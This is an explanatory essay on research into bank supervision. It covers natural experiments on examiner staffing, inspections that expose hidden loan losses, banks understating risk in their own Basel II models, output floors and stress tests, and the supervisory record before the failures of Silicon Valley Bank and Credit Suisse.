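In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised savings and loan associations (S&Ls), which took insured deposits and mostly made home mortgages. The ninth district's bank, in Little Rock, covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. Texas had tried to get the office since the 1950s, and in 1983, after Arkansas's delegation in Congress had lost influence, the national board voted to move it to Dallas. The move took place within months, the relocation packages were meagre, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division quit. Only two field supervisors remained to cover almost 500 S&Ls across 550,000 square miles. A few years later, three S&Ls per supervisor was considered the normal maximum.

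*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compares the district's federally chartered S&Ls, about 170 of them, with federally chartered S&Ls elsewhere, which had to follow identical rules. It uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at the unaffected firms from the change at the affected firms over the same period. If risky loans rose from 10% to 16% of assets in the district and from 8% to 9% elsewhere, the estimate would be 5 percentage points. The subtraction removes fixed differences between the groups and any shock that hit both alike. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the move, and their risky lending had done so in the year before it.

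After the move, S&Ls in the district shifted into commercial property, land and construction loans, which Congress had only recently opened up to them. The share of these investments in their assets rose 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than elsewhere on average, and the gap exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985. The average S&L's net worth was then about 3.5% of its assets, so losing half of an extra 7 points would have wiped out its net worth. S&Ls in the district also grew 15% to 21% more than the others. In early 1986 the national board borrowed 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for an intensive six weeks, and the extra risk-taking stopped when they arrived.

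The oil-fueled property boom in Texas is unlikely to explain the shift into risky loans. Kandrac and Schlusche found no comparable shift among commercial banks in the same district that were similar in size and business but had different supervisors. They also found the effect in Arkansas, which produced little oil, when they compared it with neighbouring Missouri, and it was no larger in Texas than in the rest of the district. A more serious limitation of the study is that the event was extreme. Supervision almost disappeared, in an industry that had insured deposits, very little capital and new freedom to lend. A 10% cut in examiners' hours at a well-capitalised bank might do much less.

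### Big fish in small districts

Hirtle and her co-authors studied a more ordinary difference in supervisory attention. The Federal Reserve's twelve districts still have the boundaries drawn in 1913, although the banking industry has moved since. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets and the largest in the St. Louis district had $26 billion. Each district's supervisors concentrate on its biggest banks, so a bank that ranks fourth in its district can get far more attention than a similar bank that ranks tenth in another. Banks in roughly the top five received more than twice the hours that their size, complexity, performance and ratings would predict.

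The three economists matched each of these top banks with two similar banks from other districts that were not among the largest there, using data from 1991 to 2014. The top banks' share of bad loans was lower by 0.48 percentage points, or about a quarter. Their return on assets was also steadier, with a 40% lower standard deviation. The gaps were widest in downturns, and the top banks did not grow more slowly or earn less. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20% more supervisory hours cut the volatility of earnings by 9% to 10% and reduce the risk of default about as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 points of capital would.

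The result for volatility is more robust than the one for bad loans, which is significant only at the 10% level in the simple comparison and has a p-value of 0.16 once the analysis allows for conditions in each district and quarter. A bank's rank is also less random than an office move. A region's leading bank may have more loyal depositors or attract better managers, which could make it safer regardless of supervision. Also matching banks on recent profits, growth and market value gave similar results, but the economists acknowledge that they cannot rule this explanation out. The comparison also excludes the very largest US banks because no similar bank exists outside the top ranks. The largest top-ranked bank with a match had just under $100 billion in assets.

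It is also unclear what the extra hours did. Top banks did not receive significantly more formal warnings or different ratings, and their capital ratios were about the same as their matches'. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervisors' questions may give a bank's own risk managers more influence, or that supervisors pass on good practice from one bank to another. They looked for signs of greater influence for risk managers in banks' filings to shareholders, but top banks were not significantly more likely than others to mention a risk committee or a chief risk officer.

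*The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Rezende and Wu, 2013) uses a legal size threshold to study the effect of more frequent examinations. US rules require larger banks to have an on-site examination every 12 months but allow smaller ones in good condition to wait 18. Banks just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike except in how often they must be examined. The threshold has also changed over time, which helps separate the effect of examinations from the effect of size. Banks that were required to have more frequent examinations lost less on their loans and made higher profits.

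This is the most relevant evidence on the September 2026 rule that moved nearly 200 more US banks to the 18-month cycle, but it covers a narrow range. In *Discussion of "The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance"* (2012), Bill Emmons of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis objected that a study of small US banks provides no general evidence about large banks or other countries.

### Getting banks to admit their losses

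A bank can hide a bad loan by lending the borrower more money. Suppose a firm owes $10 million and cannot pay $600,000 in interest. If the bank lends it the $600,000, the firm pays on time, the loan still counts as good, and the bank reports no loss. This is called evergreening, and economists call firms that survive on such loans "zombies." The bank's reported capital looks healthy while its true capital shrinks, so rules based on reported capital stop working.

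Italy's central bank chose banks for inspection almost at random and inspected them unexpectedly. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2021) found that inspected banks were more likely than others to reclassify loans as non-performing after the inspection. Passalacqua and colleagues infer that banks tend to misreport losses and keep renewing loans to weak firms unless someone checks. The inspected banks lent less for a while, then shifted their lending towards more productive firms.

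A reclassified loan shows only that the bank changed its assessment during an inspection, and the inspector may have been too pessimistic. Underperforming firms were later more likely to go out of business, as we would expect if the loans had been bad, which makes undue pessimism a less likely explanation. But a firm can also fail because its bank has just stopped lending to it, so these failures are weaker evidence than they seem.

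In *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* (2023), Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues studied two special inspection programmes in Portugal whose timing and intrusiveness surprised the banks. The first, in mid-2012, covered loans to construction and real estate firms, and the second, a year later, covered all sectors. They used a triple-difference design, which compares lending before and after an inspection, at inspected and other banks, and to zombie and healthier firms. Their quarterly data link firms to their banks, so they could compare how different banks treated the same firm in the same quarter. This rules out the possibility that inspected banks had customers whose business was collapsing faster. They also controlled for anything that made a bank cut its lending to all firms in a given quarter.

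Bonfim and colleagues found that a bank was 20% less likely to refinance a zombie firm after an inspection, and that the firms it dropped soon defaulted. They also put the effect at up to 9 percentage points. If both figures describe the same estimate, banks would otherwise have refinanced these firms about 45% of the time, so most of the refinancing continued after the inspections. Banks changed their lending only in the sectors that the inspectors had looked at. That is good evidence that the inspections caused the change, but discouraging for supervision, because the banks apparently fixed only what the inspectors saw. The inspections took place during a severe recession and the country's international bailout, when banks had unusually many losses to hide.

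In the United States, banks often correct their quarterly accounts just after an examination. Correia and colleagues found that in the year before it failed, a bank had a 30% chance of revising its reported equity downwards in the quarter after an examination, and about a 3% chance of revising it upwards. In the five years before failure, the typical bank's equity fell by about 9% of assets, and roughly 4 points of that came from revisions to accounts it had already filed. Some of these corrections would have happened anyway, but examiners must have caused at least some of them, because among banks that alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule, revisions were more common after federal examinations.

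Less supervision can make a bank less safe. After their supervisors quit, the S&Ls in the ninth district reported capital ratios 0.2 to 0.4 points higher, but their core capital, which excludes goodwill and various accounting devices, fell by about 1% of assets. In *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, Bisetti (2017) studied an unexpected cut in the Federal Reserve's off-site monitoring of banks. The affected banks managed their reported earnings more, and the stock market value of their equity fell by 7% relative to its book value. Shareholders apparently benefit from supervision, which complicates the usual view that it costs them money.

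Two recent studies examine supervision that falls short of a full inspection. *The disciplining effect of bank supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, 2025) covers Brazil's central bank, which uses software to help it supervise banks. The resulting supervisory actions led banks to reveal inconsistencies in their reported credit risk and to lend less to weaker firms. Demartis (2026) studied how much large euro-area banks set aside against losses on commercial property loans from 2020 to 2024. These amounts rose after on-site inspections and stayed higher. They also rose immediately after targeted reviews, which are lighter and reach many more banks, but that improvement faded.

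### Fewer failures or more?

Failure is the outcome that matters most, but it is hard to study because it is rare. Hirtle and colleagues could not test it. Kandrac and Schlusche estimated that the loss of supervision raised the odds of failure in the ninth district by 30%, or about 5 percentage points, which implies roughly 24 extra failures at a cost of $5.4 billion. They reached these figures indirectly, by estimating how risky loans and weak capital affected failure among S&Ls in other districts and applying the result to the extra risk in the ninth. The figures therefore depend on the assumption that a construction loan in Texas was as dangerous as one elsewhere.

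Their evidence on delay is more direct. S&Ls that failed in the district were about three times as likely as those that failed elsewhere to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year earlier, which suggests that supervisors in the district left insolvent firms open for longer. S&L failures there also cost the insurer more, by about 30% of the failed firm's assets after adjusting for other factors. Commercial bank failures in the district showed no clear difference in cost.

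In the 2008 crisis, by contrast, banks under stricter supervision failed more often. Correia, Luck and Verner again used the alternating schedule, which largely determined which state-chartered banks got a federal examination in the 18 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed. Federal examiners tend to be stricter than state ones. Banks that did and did not get a federal examination had looked almost identical at the end of 2007, but those that did were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, compared with an average risk of 3.4%. Among the banks that failed, the authorities closed the strictly supervised ones 432 days sooner, and the insurer's loss on each was smaller by about 9% of the bank's assets.

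These two results are compatible because supervisors affect bank failures in two ways. They prevent some failures by discouraging banks from taking risks, and they bring others forward by uncovering losses at banks that are already insolvent and closing those banks. In the 1980s a shortage of supervisors let banks take new risks, while by late 2008 the bad loans were already on the books. Correia and colleagues point out that supervisors close banks based on book equity, which partly depends on supervision because supervisors force banks to recognise losses. The number of failures is therefore a poor measure of whether supervision works, at least over a few years.

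The lower cost per failure should also be interpreted carefully, as a rough calculation shows. If all the banks were the same size and half of them got strict examiners, the averages and effects in the study would imply the following.

| | Lenient examiners | Strict examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| Insurer's loss per failure, as a share of assets | 28.8% | 19.6% |
| Expected loss per $100 of assets | $0.52 | $0.98 |

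Each failure costs the insurer less under strict examiners, but there are so many more failures that its total losses are higher. This holds whatever share of banks we assume was in each group. Part of the reason may be that strict examiners close banks that are in less trouble, which lowers the average cost without saving any money. Whether those closures were worthwhile depends on what happened to similar banks that lenient examiners left open. The closures were a waste if those banks recovered, but if they stayed open without recovering, the costs appeared somewhere else. The estimates of cost and speed rest on only 116 failures, and the cost estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The study covers state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets.

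### Why comparisons between countries look different

Most of these studies find that closer supervision makes banks take less risk or report their losses more honestly, whereas most cross-country studies find no reliable link between strict supervision and either crises or bank risk. Much of the disagreement arises because the two kinds of study measure different things.

The cross-country studies mostly measured legal powers, which barely changed in the natural experiments. The ninth district's S&Ls had the same regulator with the same authority in 1982 and 1984, but by 1984 almost nobody was there to use it. Every bank in Hirtle and colleagues' data has the same supervisor, the Federal Reserve. If supervisors' time and attention are what make banks safer, an index of legal powers should be only weakly related to bank safety.

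The natural experiments also measure one bank at a time, and a bank can become safer without making the financial system safer. *Stressed Banks?* examines the European Central Bank's (ECB) review of large banks' asset quality, which it carried out before taking over their supervision in 2014. Once the ECB announced the review, the banks concerned cut their riskiest securities and some lending, and nonbanks with closer ties to them bought the risk they shed. After the review, the banks increased their holdings of riskier securities again, but not of riskier loans.

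Supervisors can also shift their attention from one bank to another. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021) estimated from Federal Reserve supervisory hours that supervision reduces bank risk, but that the shift of supervisors towards large banks after 2008 raised average risk across all banks. The shift may still have been sensible, since the failure of a large bank does more damage. But if an agency has a fixed number of staff, part of the gap in risk between the most watched banks and the others may come from neglect of the others, and a country could not reproduce that part by supervising every bank more closely.

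Strict supervision may even make a country's record look worse in the short run. Supervisors who uncover losses and close banks produce more of the visible distress that is counted in lists of banking crises, while a lenient country can keep insolvent banks open and go a decade without a listed crisis.

The last difference is the countries studied. The United States, Italy and Portugal have courts and agencies that work reasonably well by world standards, and Barth and colleagues found some evidence that strong supervisors help only where political institutions are very good. *Banking supervision, monetary policy and risk-taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2019) is the most directly relevant study because it covers many countries and has a natural experiment. It combines loan records from 15 European countries, inside and outside the euro area, to see what happened when supervision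 of some banks moved from national authorities to the European level. Under European supervision, banks lent less to firms with high credit risk and more to firms with no overdue loans. The change was largest for banks operating in financially stressed countries, and Altavilla and colleagues attribute it partly to differences in the quality of national institutions.

This fits the idea that institutions matter, but supervision improved lending most in stressed countries when the supervisor came from outside. That does not show that giving more power to a weak country's own supervisors, the policy that worried Barth and colleagues, would help. The Brazilian study is better evidence that a national supervisor can make a difference outside the richest countries, though Brazil's central bank has better data and technology than most.

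Some of the disagreement remains unexplained. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache looked at individual banks and used outside assessors' grades, which reflect practice as well as law. A focus on whole banking systems or on written law therefore cannot explain why they found no effect. The remaining explanations are that the grades are too noisy, or that supervision works less well in much of the world than in the countries with natural experiments. These explanations have very different implications, and neither kind of study can show which is right.

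The size of the effect is also hard to reconcile with the cross-country evidence. If 20% more supervisory hours protected a bank as much as 1.5 to 2 points of capital, countries with well-staffed agencies should have visibly safer banks, because staffing must often differ between countries by far more than 20%. Perhaps extra hours matter less once a bank already gets many, or where a minister can overrule the supervisor, or perhaps the American estimate is too high. Too few countries have been studied with natural experiments to tell, and the existing studies come from places where a central bank keeps detailed records and lets economists use them. Many of those economists work for bank supervisors, and some study their own employer, as in the Federal Reserve district paper, which was written entirely by Fed employees. Their methods are public, but much of their data is confidential, so outsiders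 cannot easily repeat the work.

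## Did approving banks' own risk models work?

Inspectors can force a bank to admit that a loan has gone bad, but the capital a bank needs also depends on the estimated risk of its other loans. Basel II, which Germany and many other countries adopted in 2007, let large banks do much of that estimating themselves, using statistical models to set their own risk weights once supervisors had approved the models. The approved models ranked borrowers fairly well but underestimated their risk. In Germany, the best-documented case, they predicted about a third fewer defaults than occurred.

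### From a default estimate to a capital requirement

The 1988 Basel accord gave business loans the same 100% risk weight whether the borrower was a large utility or a struggling restaurant chain. The riskier loan paid more interest but required no more capital, so the rule rewarded banks for taking risk. Basel II let banks use either fixed weights much like the old ones (the standardised approach) or weights based on their own models (the internal ratings-based approach).

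A bank that chose to use its own models had to estimate each borrower's probability of default, the chance that the borrower would fail to repay within a year. Under the advanced version, it also estimated the loss given default, the share of the loan it would lose if the borrower defaulted. The bank then put these estimates into the regulators' formula.

The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the reasoning. Banks should cover their average losses from interest and provisions, so capital is for the losses above the average in a terrible year, one that only one year in a thousand should exceed. The formula first converts the normal default probability (PD) into one for that year:

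bad-year probability = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)]

Here N is the cumulative normal distribution, G is its inverse, and R is a number the Committee chose to represent how closely borrowers' fortunes move together. If PD is 1%, R is 0.19, and the formula gives N[(−2.33 + 0.44 × 3.09) / 0.90] = N(−1.08), or 14%.

The table shows the remaining steps for an unsecured €10 million loan to a large firm, using the standard loss given default of 45% and a maturity of two and a half years. The resulting risk weights match those in the Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019).

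| | Bank estimates 1% | Bank estimates 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Default probability in the bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in the bad year (45% of that) | 6.3% | 4.4% |
| After subtracting the average loss | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| After an adjustment for maturity | 7.4% | 5.6% |
| Risk weight (12.5 times that) | 92.3% | 69.6% |
| Capital needed, at 8% of the weighted loan | €739,000 | €557,000 |

With a fixed weight of 100%, the bank would need €800,000 of capital. Halving the estimate saves it €182,000 on the same loan. Cutting the estimate from 1% to 0.5% takes 23 percentage points off the risk weight, but cutting it from 2% to 1.5% takes off only 9. The bank therefore gains most by lowering its estimates for borrowers who already look safe.

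### What happened in Germany

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data applied to use their own risk models, but these were the largest and held about half of the loans. They switched to models one portfolio at a time, taking up to five years, because supervisors had hundreds of models to examine and held back those that did not yet satisfy them.

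As a result, the same bank reported default estimates both for loans whose capital requirements depended on those estimates and for loans whose requirements did not.

| Loans at the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average risk weight under the formula | 49% | 59% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

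The recession alone cannot explain this, since the estimates that did not affect capital requirements were, if anything, too cautious. Behn and colleagues also compared different banks' estimates for the same firm in the same year. These should be roughly equal, because a firm that defaults on one loan usually defaults on all of them. The estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not.

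Banks understated default risk most on the loans where doing so benefited them most. For the quarter of loans that the models rated safest, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted. Banks with less capital also reported lower default probabilities for the same firm than banks with more capital. Using actual default rates in the formula would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

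The €34.7 billion figure is probably too high. About 70% of it comes from the loans with the lowest reported risk, and sorting loans this way puts borrowers whose risk a model understated by chance into that group. An imprecise model would therefore look too optimistic there even if the bank had built it honestly. But chance errors would also make a model look too pessimistic about the riskiest group, and defaults in that group were still about 1.2 times the prediction.

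Banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, even when lending to the same firm in the same year, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than reported. However, the researchers had to infer the rates from firms' accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

The banks do not seem to have altered their estimates for existing loans, which stayed about the same when a portfolio moved to the new system. The extra bias came from new loans. By 2009, estimates were too low by 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. The models include some subjective judgements, such as how good a firm's management is, and Behn and colleagues suggest that banks had less reason to record bad impressions once doing so raised their capital requirements.

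The winner's curse is a less damning explanation. If several banks compete for a loan, the one whose model gives the lowest estimate of the firm's risk can offer the best terms, so a bank disproportionately wins loans whose risk its model has underestimated. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out, but the interest rates make them doubt that it explains everything. They do not allege fraud.

Supervisors could easily miss the problem because they assessed one model at a time and did not see the interest rates on the loans. In a portfolio of 500 loans with a predicted default rate of 1.8% and a true rate of 2.6%, a supervisor would expect 9 defaults and see about 13. Chance alone moves the count by about 3 in a typical year, so 13 defaults would not prove that the model is wrong. The pattern becomes clear only across many banks and several years.

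### Where supervision was stronger

*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) followed 115 banks in 21 OECD countries from 2004 to 2010. After a supervisor approved a bank's models, the bank's average risk weight fell by 2.9 percentage points, from a typical level of 51.5%. For the average bank, this raised the reported capital ratio from 10.6% to 11.2% with no new capital.

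The fall in risk weights was largest at weakly capitalised banks, which had the most to gain from it. Such a fall can be legitimate, since a bank may have moved into safer assets or the old categories may have overstated its risk. Mariathasan and Merrouche also found that, among banks that later failed or had to be rescued, average risk weights rose beforehand at those still using the old approach, as they should, but not at those using their own models.

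The fall was smaller in countries with stronger external auditing and larger in countries where the supervisor had many model-using banks to oversee. The audit measure uses seven questions from the World Bank survey. Countries differed most on whether auditors must report misconduct to supervisors, whether supervisors can take auditors to court, and whether the rules specify what an audit must cover. The official supervisory power index includes questions similar to the first two, so a few specific powers may matter here even though the full index predicts little about crises.

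This evidence is weaker than the German study's. It covers only 21 countries, and the ones with many model-using banks differ from the rest in other ways, such as having larger financial sectors. When the researchers controlled for loan type, which left 148 observations, the average effect was significant only if they dropped the year controls. They also had to infer banks' motives indirectly. Weak banks did not report more bad loans after approval, which the researchers take as a sign that the models were sound, but they acknowledge that weak banks may have been slower to admit that loans had gone bad.

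### The case for internal models

Supporters of internal models say that crude categories are worse because they treat very different borrowers alike. The German data partly support this view. The approved models were slightly better than those still awaiting approval at separating future defaulters from other borrowers, even though the approved models' risk estimates were too low overall.

*Uses and abuses of modelling adjustments*, a Europe Economics study for a lobby group of large European banks, cites a Basel Committee estimate that 75% of the variation in credit risk weights reflects real differences in risk. Mariathasan and Merrouche's *Capital adequacy and hidden risk* cites a similar split among its evidence against the models. In a European Banking Authority comparison of 89 banks, fundamentals could not explain almost 30% of the variation. Neither figure shows whether the weights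 are high enough. If every bank halved its default estimates, the differences between banks would reflect risk about as well as before, but all of them would have too little capital.

An article on the economics site VoxEU reports that average risk weights at Europe's 50 largest banking groups fell significantly between 2008 and 2014, while credit risk rose in most countries.

In an earlier version of their paper, Mariathasan and Merrouche tested how well different capital ratios predicted bank failures in 2007–2010. For banks under Basel II, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better when the risk of a crisis was low, and the simple ratio of capital to total assets predicted it better when that risk was high. This weakens the defence of banks' own risk models, because capital matters most in a crisis.

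### Floors, the leverage ratio and model reviews

So when supervisors approve risk measurements that banks produce themselves, the measurements tend to favour the banks, whether or not anyone at the banks intends to mislead. Regulators have responded mainly by limiting how far the models can lower a bank's capital requirements.

The current Basel rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), require banks to use a default probability of at least 0.05% for a company. This minimum does little to correct the underestimates in Germany, where the safest quarter of loans had an average estimate of 0.06% and a default rate nine times as high.

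Under the output floor in the final Basel III package of 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give. If the fixed weights of the standardised approach produce €100 billion and the bank's models produce €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. Basel II also had a temporary floor, which BIS documents show falling from 95% to 80% of the 1988 requirement over three years.

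A floor has an effect only when modelled risk weights fall far below the fixed ones. In the German data, loans under approved models had an average risk weight of 49%, against 62% for loans still on fixed weights. The ratio is about 80%, so a bank with these averages would have comfortably cleared a 72.5% floor while still understating its risk. The comparison is rough because the two groups of loans were not identical.

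The United States has rejected the output floor, according to *Europe’s next chore* (Wilkes, 2026), and its broader Basel III proposal had no deadline as of May 2026, according to *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026). The European Union is phasing the floor in, which will raise banks' risk-weighted assets by an average of 8% by 2033, according to *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025).

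That increase may never fully take effect. One option under discussion in the EU is to make the transitional relief permanent. *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) found that this option would give banks the biggest cut by 2033. In October, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that France's supervisor wants permanent changes and that its Finnish and Dutch counterparts are resisting. On 1 December, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* (Alexander, 2026) reported the French argument that supervisors' reviews and repairs of the models have already dealt with the unjustified variation in risk weights.

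The European Central Bank ran the main review, which began in 2017 and involved more than 200 on-site examinations. The ECB reported in 2021 that the review had added about €275 billion to banks' risk-weighted assets, so the French argument has some force. But a floor still works if later reviewers are less careful, whereas a review corrects only the models that exist at the time.

The leverage ratio compares capital with total assets, ignoring risk weights, so a bank cannot improve it by lowering its default estimates. Basel III sets the minimum at 3%. Its drawback is that it distinguishes between risks even less than the 1988 categories did, requiring the same capital for a government bond and a construction loan. Regulators therefore use it as a backstop. Anginer and colleagues found that many countries had introduced a binding leverage ratio by 2016, though American regulators eased the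 version for their largest banks in late 2025.

Behn and colleagues doubt that supervisors could solve the problem by building the models themselves, because banks would adjust their lending to whatever the official model failed to measure.

### Adapting to stress tests

Public stress tests come close to that alternative. The supervisor describes an imaginary recession and estimates whether each large bank would have enough capital left at the end. The US Federal Reserve uses its own models for this and publishes each bank's results.

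Banks adapt to these tests as well. Marcia Cornett and colleagues found that American banks facing the Fed's test raised their capital ratios more than other banks did in the quarter the test began, and that the increase then reversed. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala compared the Fed's 2013 and 2014 tests and found that projected losses were very similar from one year to the next. A bank that can predict its result can choose assets that the test treats leniently.

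The European banks that sold risky securities just for the ECB's 2014 review did much the same. The sales were real, so the review correctly measured what the banks held on the day, but it was a poor guide to what they would hold a year later.

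## Why did closely supervised banks still fail?

Banks can also change their own models when they dislike the results. Silicon Valley Bank did this twice in 2022, with its supervisors' knowledge, and failed in March 2023. Nine days later, Switzerland arranged a rescue of Credit Suisse, which its financial supervisor had inspected more than a hundred times in five years. To prevent a failure, supervisors have to see the problem, decide to act and have the power to make the bank change. The American supervisors saw part of the problem and were slow to act, while the Swiss supervisor blamed its limited powers.

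### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits from technology start-ups and their investors and quadrupled in size within a few years. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with 45% across the industry, so the holders of nearly all its deposits had reason to withdraw them if they doubted the bank. SVB had put much of that money into long-dated government and mortgage bonds. These carried almost no risk of default, but with an average duration of 6.2 years they lost about 6% of their value for every percentage point that interest rates rose. Accounting rules let SVB keep most of them on its books at their original value as long as it planned to hold them to maturity. At the end of 2022 it reported $15 billion of equity, but at market prices its equity was minus $3 billion. These figures come from *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) by Daniel Tarullo,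 a Harvard law professor who led the Federal Reserve's work on bank regulation until 2017.

In the seven weeks after SVB failed, the Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own supervision of the bank and published many of the confidential documents. The table is based on that review. A "finding" is a written demand that the bank fix a problem, and CAMELS ratings run from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient).

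| Date | What supervisors found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to May 2021 | Annual examinations rate SVB 2 overall and 1 for liquidity. From 2020, examiners see it breaching its own limit on interest rate risk. | They make no formal finding on the breaches. |
| February to July 2021 | SVB passes $100 billion in assets and moves to the programme for large banks. | A new, more experienced team takes over. |
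| 2 November 2021 | Six findings on liquidity, including a poor stress test and a weak emergency funding plan. | The team considers a downgrade for governance but postpones the rating. |
| 31 May 2022 | Three urgent findings, on the board, risk management and internal audit. | SVB has 90 days to respond and hires new risk officers. |
| July 2022 | SVB's own stress test shows too little cash for 30 days of withdrawals, an apparent breach of a new rule. | Supervisors treat the shortfall as "operational" and issue no order. |
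| 17 August 2022 | The overall and management ratings fall from 2 to 3, and liquidity from 1 to 2. Interest rate risk stays at 2. | Supervisors start drafting an informal agreement on repairs. |
| 15 November 2022 | SVB's interest rate simulations are unreliable. | Supervisors plan to cut the interest rate rating to 3 but never send the letter. |
| 1 December 2022 | A memo warns senior officials that clients have withdrawn a net $49 billion during the year. | In early 2023 supervisors still record few concerns about SVB's cash. |
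| 8 to 10 March 2023 | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Depositors withdraw over $40 billion on 9 March. | California's regulator closes the bank. The agreement is still a draft. |

Supervisors saw SVB's poor management more clearly than the danger it had created. They criticised the bank's liquidity stress test in 2021, yet in their August 2022 rating letter they still described its cash buffer as sufficient. Two weeks later, SVB's model showed a 30-day shortfall of roughly $18 billion. In October the bank changed the model's assumptions, which cut the modelled need by about $13 billion without adding any cash. Tarullo finds it hard to imagine a clearer warning sign, but supervisors, who knew about the changes, planned to assess them in 2023.

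Interest rate risk got even less attention. In some years a single examiner covered it along with the bond portfolio and liquidity, all in two to three weeks. In April 2022 SVB began to assume that its depositors would stay longer. Cheap deposits that stay are worth more to a bank when rates rise, so the new assumption offset some of the modelled losses on the bonds without reducing the bank's risk. Supervisors had discussed a full examination of interest rate risk for 2022 but put it off until the third quarter of 2023.

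Good ratings had also made problems harder to find. As the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* explains, guidelines for smaller banks led examiners to spend less time on areas that looked safe. Because SVB had the top rating for liquidity, examiners reviewed its liquidity only lightly and were unlikely to find anything that would lower the rating. When a larger team of specialists looked in 2021, it found basic weaknesses in every area it covered.

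Supervisors took even longer to decide to act than to see the problem. In November 2021 the new team thought that SVB's governance might deserve a "deficient" grade. Officials concluded that they did not yet have the evidence, partly because their colleagues had rated the bank satisfactory only months earlier. The downgrade took another nine months. The agreement that should have followed needed approval from several offices, and some officials wanted to wait for the results of further examinations. SVB also spent much of 2022 without a chief risk officer, which large banks must have. Supervisors chose not to cite the violation because the bank was trying to fill the post.

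SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised SVB. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2023), the Fed's inspector general found that officials had considered removing him from the board but feared this would reveal the bank's declining condition. Fed staff in Washington, who grade the regional Reserve Banks, gave San Francisco's large-bank supervision their top mark for 2022 and praised the ability of the team supervising SVB.

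The supervisors had the legal powers to act. The reviewers thought the findings of May 2022 could have justified an enforcement action limiting SVB's risk-taking, but its effect would have depended on timing. In late 2021, interest rates were still low, and SVB still had hedges that would have paid out as rates rose. It began removing the hedges in March 2022 and had none left by July. By the end of 2022, selling bonds to raise cash would have exposed SVB's losses, and that exposure set off the run in March 2023.

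Arranging to borrow against the bonds would have been safer, and supervisors had criticised SVB's emergency funding plan in November 2021. Sixteen months later, the bank had still not tested borrowing from the Fed's emergency lending facility or pledged much collateral there. The reviewers doubted that better preparation would have saved it from a run of that size.

The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that the reviewers wrote quickly and with hindsight. Tarullo adds that such reviews include little about what each official argued at the time, so readers often can't tell whether an examiner raised a concern and lost the argument.

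### Credit Suisse

The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA, 2023) carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, between 2018 and 2022. It recorded 382 points for the bank to fix and rated 113 of them high or critical risk. FINMA attributes the bank's collapse to poorly executed strategy, repeated scandals and management errors, which drove away clients until the bank faced immediate insolvency in March 2023.

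FINMA also used many of its powers. Swissinfo reports that it brought enforcement proceedings and tightened its measures over the years until it reached its legal limits. During the crisis, it wrote off a class of the bank's bonds designed to absorb losses, and bondholders challenged the decision in court. Thomas Hirschi, who heads FINMA's banks division, said it had intervened early and resolutely, but that the bank's managers often resisted its instructions and asked for looser rules (The Swiss Times' *Finma harshly criticizes former CS management* (2023)). He added that preventing a bank's collapse is not the supervisor's responsibility.

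FINMA could not fine banks. It has since asked for that power and for a regime that holds named senior managers responsible for their areas. The power to fine might not have changed much, because Credit Suisse had already paid heavy fines to other authorities, and these were among the costs that forced it to keep raising capital. SVB also failed, although US supervisors can fine banks. Holding managers personally responsible might have been more effective, because shareholders bear most of the cost of a fine on the bank.

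FINMA's account is also a judgement on its own work, and FINMA had left one of its strongest tools partly unused. In 2017 it let Credit Suisse's parent company value its subsidiaries more generously in its capital calculations. The Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) criticised this relief, without which the parent would have missed its capital requirements by 2022. The inquiry mainly blamed the bank's managers, but it also concluded that the authorities should have been more alert to the danger, according to Wenger's *What has Switzerland learned from the Credit Suisse debacle* (2025). For a supervisor with few other powers, this is the kind of forbearance that matters most, because a breach of capital requirements gives it firm legal grounds to intervene.

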